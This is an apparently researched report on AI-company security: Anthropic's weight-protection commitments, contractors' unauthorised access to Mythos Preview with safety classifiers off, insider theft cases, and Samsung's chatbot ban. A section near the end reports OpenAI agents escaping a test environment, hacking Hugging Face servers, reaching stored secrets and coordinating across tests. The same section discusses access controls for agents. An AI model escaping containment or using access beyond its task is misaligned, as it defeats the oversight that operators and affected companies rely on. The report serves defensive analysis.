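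Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, the company will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy no longer includes the list of attackers. Anthropic had come to regard lists of specific controls as too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer can make that its systems are safe. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that it still hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attackers, but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones.

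Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. For models that could automate research, the recommendation includes protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive, a group the 2025 footnote left out. But Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally.

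One fairly firm commitment in the new policy requires Anthropic to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, or report noteworthy changes. The first report, in February 2026, included a section on the security of model weights. Outsiders can compare successive reports, although Anthropic may redact details that would help an attacker. But they can no longer check whether the company has kept a promise to stop a named group of attackers.

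Anthropic's two main American rivals took different approaches in the frameworks they published in 2025. The September version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND levels for particular capabilities: about SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research. The April version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described controls in more general terms, such as limits on who can reach the weights and regular checks by outside auditors. DeepMind's numbered levels are easy to compare with Anthropic's standard. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so DeepMind's recommendation for weapons-capable models included no more protection against insiders than Anthropic's shortened promise did.

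### The case that Anthropic was breaking its own rule

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post arguing that the company was probably in breach of Version 2.2. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, starts from the point that weights are at most as secure as the machines of the company that hosts them. The rest of the argument has four steps:

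1. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have one.
2. These companies offer Claude in many regions, so the weights must sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to a machine running Claude, and could get around the supervision that would normally catch it.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights.

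The first two steps are fairly well supported, though the second relies on where Claude is sold rather than on a published list of sites. The third is a guess about how well a cloud company's controls would work against its own leadership. For the fourth, Habryka points to an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to protect a model from someone with physical access. Habryka says most of those measures are not yet standard practice and takes the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts lack some of them.

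Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These are one person's estimates and are not based on data. Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised in writing. Habryka did not call the hosting arrangement reckless.

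Anthropic could have tried to defend itself with the exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Habryka rejects this defense, partly because a team with physical access would not need a new attack on unknown flaws. But the exception depends on what a group is capable of, not on the method it uses in a particular attack. Google plausibly belongs among the ten, since it has some of the world's best-known hunters of software flaws and more money than many states. Habryka's stronger objection is that if companies like Google count, it becomes hard to keep the list to about ten.

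### Anthropic's reply and the meaning of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including those of cloud partners, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka later reported that Clinton had also sent him a short private reply pointing to the May 2025 change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders.

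Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, relied on that change. Karnofsky read "insiders" as a term that can include people at a partner company, and a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA supports this. Karnofsky also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with executives' approval. Karnofsky's main worry at this level of capability was terrorists, and a theft by Amazon or Google would do little to help them.

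Habryka found this reading strained. Most people Habryka asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors, and expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone who could access a machine that processes weights. A company could then have a competitor host its weights and treat the competitor's executives as insiders, whom it had not promised to stop.

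Karnofsky then narrowed the claim. By "sophisticated insiders" Karnofsky had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against partner staff who could reach the machines without having that authorisation, while admitting not to know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. After this exchange, the two readings stood as follows:

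| Person | Habryka's reading of ASL-3 | Karnofsky's later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorised access to weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Partner's employee with authorised access to weights | Covered | Excluded |
| Partner's employee who can reach the machine but has no authorised access | Covered | Covered, and Anthropic probably has adequate protection |

For the second row, Habryka's reading of the wording is the more natural one. Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the thieves it covered and attached the footnote about insiders to those words. It dealt with partners' data centres separately, under "third-party environments". But in everyday security work, organisations often count a partner with authorised access as an insider, so Karnofsky's reading is not absurd.

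The third row is a factual question, and probably the more important one, because far more people can reach a machine than have permission to read what is on it. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro System, the basis of its cloud servers, so that no employee can access customers' data, whatever their privileges. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of breaking into computers. Both points can be true, because a design that stops a curious technician may still fail against a team that has weeks alone with the hardware and an executive's protection.

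### What would decide it, and what auditors have checked

Four kinds of evidence would go most of the way towards settling the dispute:

- the internal report in which Anthropic argued that it had met ASL-3, which should show whom it counted as an insider at the time;
- the number of people at each partner with authorised access to the weights, and the number who can reach the machines without it;
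- technical proof of whether the weights stay encrypted while the model runs, and of who holds the keys;
- a test in which hired attackers start with a data-centre employee's access and a manager's help, and try to get the weights out.

The internal report could settle what Anthropic meant in May 2025, but it would take the other evidence, rather than an argument over a footnote, to show whether the company was safe.

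The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro System and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims that its staff lack access. This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, but the review did not cover Anthropic's other cloud partners, Google and Microsoft, or the particular arrangements for Claude.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security. The company expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, tests of a sample of its controls, and test attacks by well-known outside experts. It may have commissioned such work without publishing it, since a detailed account would help an attacker.

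The current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check that a Risk Report came out on time, but not whether a thief could have taken the weights. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and redacts important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review at any time. It had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

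*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outside estimate that security at leading AI companies is roughly at RAND's SL3. If that is right for Anthropic, its defences against insiders are better than its 2025 promise required. But the estimate is for the whole industry, so it doesn't show what a technician at one data centre could do.

Anthropic's later plans suggest that it takes physical access seriously. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its roadmap, although it had done little work on the matching physical controls. It also added data-centre security to its goals for July 2027, because it is building its own data centres. A cloud partner would not have physical access to those, but Anthropic would be responsible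 for their physical security.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave access only to selected organisations to let them secure their own systems first. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group got in partly through access held at one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that someone outside the programme could use the model, but weaker evidence of how many people used it, for how long and for what.

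In Anthropic's first statement, a spokesperson told Jungco (2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*) little more than that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Jungco dates the access to within days of the release, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* repeats the report that it began the same day.

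Anthropic published more detail in its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's summary, an outsider tipped off the company in April. Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose staff rate and correct models' answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This access was possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

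This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model, the contractor and the two weeks all match. However, The Next Web does not say so, and "a few contractors" is not quite the same as a group from an online forum. One contractor may have shared access with the others, or there may have been two overlapping groups.

According to the Risk Report, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks. These are the company's own findings, but they fit the rest of the account, because an API key gives no access to the weights file. The contractors broke a rule about who may use an unreleased model, whereas the ASL-3 security standard and the dispute over cloud partners concern who could copy one.

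Because of this difference, Anthropic was able to contain the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and close the route the same day, which would have been impossible with a stolen copy of the weights. But the company had failed to notice the problem for weeks, and it learned of it from someone else.

### Contractors without filters

The contractors who reached Mythos Preview also had access to it without one of its main safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the same document, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

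A setting meant for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside firms had vetted the workers, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable weapon-makers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

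Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

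Anthropic's February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for revealing failures it did not have to disclose, assuming it has not left out the worst.

### Giving outsiders access safely

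Developers have to give some outsiders access because they need contractors to train models, partners to host them, and independent evaluators to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied access for evaluators for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on 39 experts and three workshops, with support from Google, which has an interest in the outcome as a developer. They describe how developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information to do their work properly.

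The RUSI researchers distinguish access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights themselves. They then set six types of access against seven categories of risk and rate how serious each combination is. Contractors who label data fall outside their study, but four of the categories fit the Mythos Preview case well:

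| RUSI's risk category | What happened with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Anthropic found that nobody had taken weights |
| Credential compromise | Contractors obtained a key for models outside their work |
| Access persistence | The route stayed open for several weeks |
| Safety bypass | The contractors had no need to bypass the biological filters, which were already off |

All of this happened with black-box access, the shallowest kind. Such access can be dangerous even when the developer keeps the weights, because users can still use the model's capabilities. If the developer considers a model too dangerous for general release, being able to use it may be most of what an attacker wants.

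Hurel and colleagues base their controls on familiar principles: give each person only the access that the task requires, end it on a set date, and assume that somebody will eventually break in. They also assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can suppose that the other is taking care of it. A clause for contractors and evaluators along these lines might run:

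> Staff of another organisation may use an unreleased model only with a key that belongs to one named person and works only for the models that person's task requires. Every key expires after 30 days. Safety filters stay on unless the developer's security team approves an exception in writing. A setting that turns off a filter must not also turn off the log.

The last sentence would have been the most useful during those eleven months. An expiry date helps less if a flaw lets people obtain new keys, as one might have in April, so the developer also has to watch for keys being used to access models that the holder's task doesn't require.

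Pressure for deeper access is growing. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them more access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. According to its roadmap, it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such arrangements. If the evaluators' work requires white-box access, the weights rule will apply to them as it does to staff. Of the interfaces RAND describes, the one that lets users run any code but limits the output would probably suit them best.

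## Insiders who leaked or took secrets from AI companies

Model weights have leaked at least twice after a company shared them with outsiders. Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 each sent a model's weights to selected people outside the company, and both files ended up on a public message board. The later cases involve employees, and the secrets are mostly documents, code and conversations.

### Two leaks from people with early access

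Meta released LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023. Only researchers it approved case by case could download the weights, according to the security news site CyberScoop. In early March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model then spread by torrent, in which downloaders share pieces of the files with one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to take down. Someone also asked for the torrent link to be added to Meta's research page on GitHub.

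The leak was visible to anyone, including Meta. Meta's approval covered only the researcher who had applied, but the company had no technical means of enforcing that limit once the file was on someone else's computer. A spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers as a way to have the models evaluated. That June, the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk beforehand and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. Nobody appears to have faced charges over the leak.

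After a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and users began to guess where it came from, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The leaked copy was quantised, which means it stored each number less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, which can help a developer identify whose copy leaked. Mensch described the model as an old one, built on Meta's Llama 2. In most early user tests, it still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model, according to The Decoder. No lawsuit or criminal charge seems to have followed.

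In both cases the developer gave recipients the file and relied on them not to share it. The interfaces that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards would have let the same people use the models without holding a copy. Anthropic took that approach with Mythos Preview in 2026, which mattered because the model had many early users. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access. Outsiders also gained access, but Anthropic could revoke it.

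### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The fullest court record concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software for Google's supercomputing data centres, a job that gave him access to confidential information about their hardware, their software and the AI models they supported. These details come from *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the US Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of the first charges.

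Prosecutors alleged that Ding began copying files from Google's network to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from late October, meeting investors for that company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there, and a document about it included a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

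According to the indictment, this broke both his employment agreement and a code of conduct he had signed when he joined. Google also used DLP software to detect confidential material, but Ding allegedly changed the form of the material before uploading it, and the software didn't detect it. A colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

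Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024). This was 19 months after the first alleged upload. In Tucker's account, the discovery came from Ding's public activity, which a scan of outgoing files would not have detected.

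On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors had first counted more than 500 files. At trial they presented evidence of more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a specialised network card. They would help a rival build the machines used to train AI models, but they were not model weights.

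On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling undid what the Justice Department had in January called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Chhabria upheld all seven theft convictions and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

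Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500.

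Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so they do not restore the espionage finding.

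### xAI and the engineer who left for OpenAI

xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, on 28 August 2025. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and, according to the complaint, had access to components across all of xAI's technology, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. In a company that small, a rule that limits people to what their work requires may not limit anyone very much.

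xAI alleges that Li copied confidential material to a personal system on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. On leaving, he signed a statement that he had returned or deleted all company data, according to NTD's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. The company also accuses him of hiding his traces. It says that its security team noticed irregularities during a routine check. If that is accurate, xAI found the problem far sooner than Google did, though still after the material had gone.

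Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares shortly before leaving. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it comes from xAI, which is suing him.

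At a hearing on 2 September 2025, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, and the judge did so later that day. A restraining order limits what a defendant may do while a case proceeds and is not a finding of theft. The lawyer worried that obeying parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, has explained that if Li refuses to answer xAI's questions, the company can ask the court to draw conclusions against him, but if he answers, the FBI may be able to use what he says. Neither the civil suit nor the criminal investigation seems to have produced a public finding that Li stole anything.

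xAI also sued OpenAI, and that case is over. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a first version in February 2026 and a revised one on 15 June, this time "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot file it again. Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had pointed to questions that OpenAI asked Li about past projects while recruiting him. Lin called such questions a "routine" part of hiring and warned that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The judge did not have to decide whether Li had taken the material.

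In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, one of whom had become OpenAI's chief hardware officer, alleging that they stole secrets about consumer devices, according to PPC Land. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is lawful in California, but that taking and using the competitor's confidential documents would be a problem. Apple's claims are still allegations and don't involve AI models, but the same distinction applies to AI researchers, who can lawfully take their experience to a rival as long as they don't take confidential files.

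### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder covered with toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had planted it about two days earlier. On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

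ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that Alfozan had access to the building but, according to the criminal complaint, no authority to enter the conference room or join its meetings. People there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. The room had no camera when the device was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which, according to the FBI, filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The article also reports an allegation that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

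Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but not with stealing trade secrets. He first appeared in court on 13 October, and no court had tested the evidence by then. OpenAI fired him and reports no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, though that does not establish whether any recorded conversation left the building.

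The officials who announced the arrest spoke of foreign threats and national security. But according to ABC News, the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. The Ding case gives good reason to consider separately whether an employee took secrets and whether he did it for a government, since a court may find only the first.

Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* argued that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. That is sensible advice, but if the allegation is true, OpenAI already had a rule that kept this engineer out of the meetings and lacked a locked door or a camera to enforce it. Controls on files would not have helped, because the device recorded people talking.

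### Has anyone stolen the weights of an unreleased model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with that finding because in both cases the developer had handed over the file. The distinction matters to security teams because a recipient who breaks a promise doesn't have to defeat the company's defences, as a thief would. It hardly matters to the public, since anyone could download the file either way.

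No case since then clearly changes the answer:

| Case | Did model weights get out? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Anyone could download them |
| Mistral, 2024 | Yes | The chief executive confirmed it |
| Ding, convicted in 2026 | No sign of it | The theft convictions concern hardware and software designs |
| Li, sued in 2025 | Unknown | xAI accuses him of taking its code base |
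| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Alfozan, charged in 2026 | No sign of it | OpenAI's statement |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Possibly, but incomplete models | The company's notice to customers |

No public evidence shows that an employee was involved in the Fireworks case, the closest to a confirmed theft. For Mythos Preview and Alfozan, the only public evidence is the word of a company with an interest in the answer. Recent thefts may also not have been discovered yet. If a theft of weights in May 2025 stayed hidden for 19 months, as Ding's activities allegedly did, the company would not find out until December 2026.

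File size may also help explain why weights figure so little in the court cases. Two thousand pages of plain text, roughly as many as Ding took, take up about 6 megabytes. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer them in half a second, compared with 44 hours for the illustrative weight file.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

In their 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace the difficulty to where know-how is kept. A company can put its weights on a few servers and control who opens them, but it cannot do the same with a training method, which may exist in code on developers' laptops, internal documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of the people who devised it. Even if the company protects the code perfectly, someone can still leak the method by photographing a slide or talking to a friend.

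The researchers identify several properties that affect how well a company can guard a particular method. One is size, since a person can memorise a trick that takes two sentences to explain but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are how many people need the method for their work, where it is written down, and whether a competitor can infer it from a model's answers or speed. A method's value seems to have little to do with how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is both very valuable and compact.

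The study lists 44 ways to obtain such know-how, compared with the 38 in RAND's earlier report on weights. Its experts rated human sources, along with weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, down to amateurs. These ratings are rough, because the 20 experts judged the feasibility of each route only with a yes or a no, and the researchers then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. But the result makes sense, because getting an engineer to talk about work requires no special equipment.

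RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know a whole method and few machines hold it. The study sets out five insight security levels (ISLs) that resemble the levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, an insider-threat detection programme and separate network segments. RAND thinks a normal company could probably manage this level. The top two levels can require sealed facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

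Compartmentalisation greatly hinders research. People who improve a training method usually have to know how the rest of it works, and teams cannot use ideas that other teams keep to themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect high-level security for methods to interfere with daily work more than equally strong security for weights. They think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. Such a company would be accepting that determined insiders could take some of its methods.

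An employee who resigns can return a laptop and delete files, but no technical measure can erase what they remember, and California law lets them work for a competitor. xAI could ask a judge to restrain Li, but it could not stop OpenAI from asking him ordinary questions about his past work. The best way to protect this knowledge may be to keep the employees who have it, or to advance quickly enough that it goes out of date.

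### AI agents as insiders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and reached credentials and some private data, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, presumably login keys.

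The incident resembles the human cases in that OpenAI had warnings and did not act on them. In late May, staff noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert flagged suspicious activity, and the responders decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals should have led it to step in earlier.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, traced activity against Hugging Face back to 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's event, but other researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. Two people familiar with a separate incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, said OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only after an AI safety group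 had found it.

The EU Code of Practice already counts AI systems among possible insiders, but many ordinary access rules assume the insider is human. Ding and Li had signed agreements, and each had a career, money and liberty to lose. Those agreements and risks did not stop Ding, but they probably stop many other people. An agent has no job to lose and cannot go to prison, so a company has to rely on technical limits on what the agent can reach. Rules that depend on intent also work poorly for agents. Ding's espionage convictions failed because prosecutors could not prove his intent, and an agent's intent would be even harder to prove. It is simpler to forbid the access itself, whatever the reason.

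Approval by a second person also needs rethinking. The control works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, and OpenAI's agents went further than that, since agents in separate tests shared information and continued each other's work. An approval from a second agent therefore adds little. A clause for agents might run:

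Every AI agent has its own account and a named employee responsible for it. The account gives access only to what the current task requires and closes when the task ends. Only a person may approve an agent's request for more access. If an agent reaches anything outside its task, the security team stops the run before investigating.

The last sentence is the hardest to put into practice. Stopping a long test can waste days of expensive computing, and most alerts will probably be harmless, so the staff on duty will be tempted to let the run finish. The company has to agree in advance to accept those losses, and authorize the staff to stop a run without first asking the team that wants the results.

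## Samsung's 2023 ban and what happens to text pasted into a chatbot

The best-known breach of the data rule happened in March 2023, when employees at the South Korean manufacturer Samsung Electronics put company information into ChatGPT to work faster. Samsung restricted such tools within weeks, and about three years later it began giving ChatGPT to its staff.

### Three incidents in under 20 days

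Samsung's Device Solutions (DS) division makes chips, and its Device eXperience (DX) division makes phones and home appliances. The company had blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On 11 March 2023 the chip division lifted its block so that staff could keep up with the technology, and told them to enter no private information. The phone division kept its block. These details come from Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, a report for the magazine Economist Korea, which described three incidents:

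- One employee hit an error in a program that downloads measurements of chip-making equipment, pasted in all the faulty source code and asked for a fix.
- Another pasted in code for tracking yield (the share of chips that work) and defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to improve it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, turned the recording into text with the Naver Clova app, and asked ChatGPT for minutes. This employee probably gave the meeting to a second outside company, Naver, before OpenAI received it.

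Samsung responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, about a third of a page of English or roughly 340 Korean characters in the usual encoding. The limit would have stopped anyone from pasting a long program or transcript all at once. But an employee could still split a 100-kilobyte program across about 100 questions, and a password or a yield figure fits into one.

Samsung told Jeong that it was difficult to confirm an internal matter, but it later acknowledged in a memo that engineers had uploaded source code. The memo confirms the code leak, while the account of the meeting still depends mostly on one magazine's sources. Jeong also said the code had become training data. OpenAI received the code, and its terms allowed it to train on what users typed, but nobody has shown that it trained on Samsung's code.

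### The ban

Samsung announced the ban in a memo to its phone division, which had kept its block in March. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) dates the memo to 28 April. Staff could no longer use ChatGPT, Google Bard or Bing's chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Elsewhere they could use such tools but not enter company information or personal information related to their work. The chip division, where the three incidents had happened, cut back its use of the tools without banning them entirely.

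Samsung imposed the ban because outside companies store pasted text on their own servers, the text is hard to retrieve and delete, and other users might see it, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo in The Japan Times (2023). In a company survey that April, 65% of respondents thought such services posed a security risk.

*Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that employees who broke the security policy risked dismissal. Samsung soon clarified that the ban was temporary. It also promised staff its own tools for translating and summarising documents, thereby admitting that they needed such tools.

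### How Samsung came to allow ChatGPT again

For about three years Samsung steered staff towards Gauss, its own AI platform. In April and May 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with 2,500 employees. According to Digital Today, it decided to give access only to staff who had completed security training. The phone division officially allowed all three services on 12 June (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Gauss remains in use because it connects to the company's internal systems.

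Reports conflict on when the chip division got outside AI tools. Nam wrote on 11 June that the division had not yet set a date for them. TechBriefly (2026) reported eleven days later that it had already been using Claude and had opened ChatGPT on 12 June. OpenAI's announcement, *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), supports the broader point that chip staff were getting ChatGPT, because it covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all phone-division employees worldwide.

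The product is ChatGPT Enterprise, which differs from the ChatGPT of March 2023 mainly in the contract and the administrator's controls. OpenAI's announcement mentions data protection and user management but gives no retention period. Samsung was still planning detailed rules for different jobs when the rollout began, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. 서 (2026) reports in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* that Samsung affiliates were recruiting AI security and governance staff at the same time.

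### Other early bans

Samsung's rival SK Hynix had banned chatbots at work by May 2023, but by June 2026 it too was adopting outside AI tools, according to Edaily's *챗GPT·제미나이 필요한데…AI비서냐 AI스파이냐는 걱정* (2026). Edaily reports that security worries remain high because chipmakers handle what South Korea classes as national core technology.

JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT for its staff worldwide in February 2023. It did so under its general policy on outside software, reportedly not because of a particular incident (Semafor, *The companies now banning their workers from using ChatGPT*). By July 2024 the bank had given its own chatbot, LLM Suite, to about 50,000 employees (Fortune, 2024), but it still barred consumer chatbots (ITPro, *JP Morgan rolls out in-house chatbot to boost productivity*). By June 2026 staff were choosing from a list of approved models. The bank removed Claude from the list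 in Hong Kong because of Anthropic's licensing terms, not a leak (The Next Web, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*).

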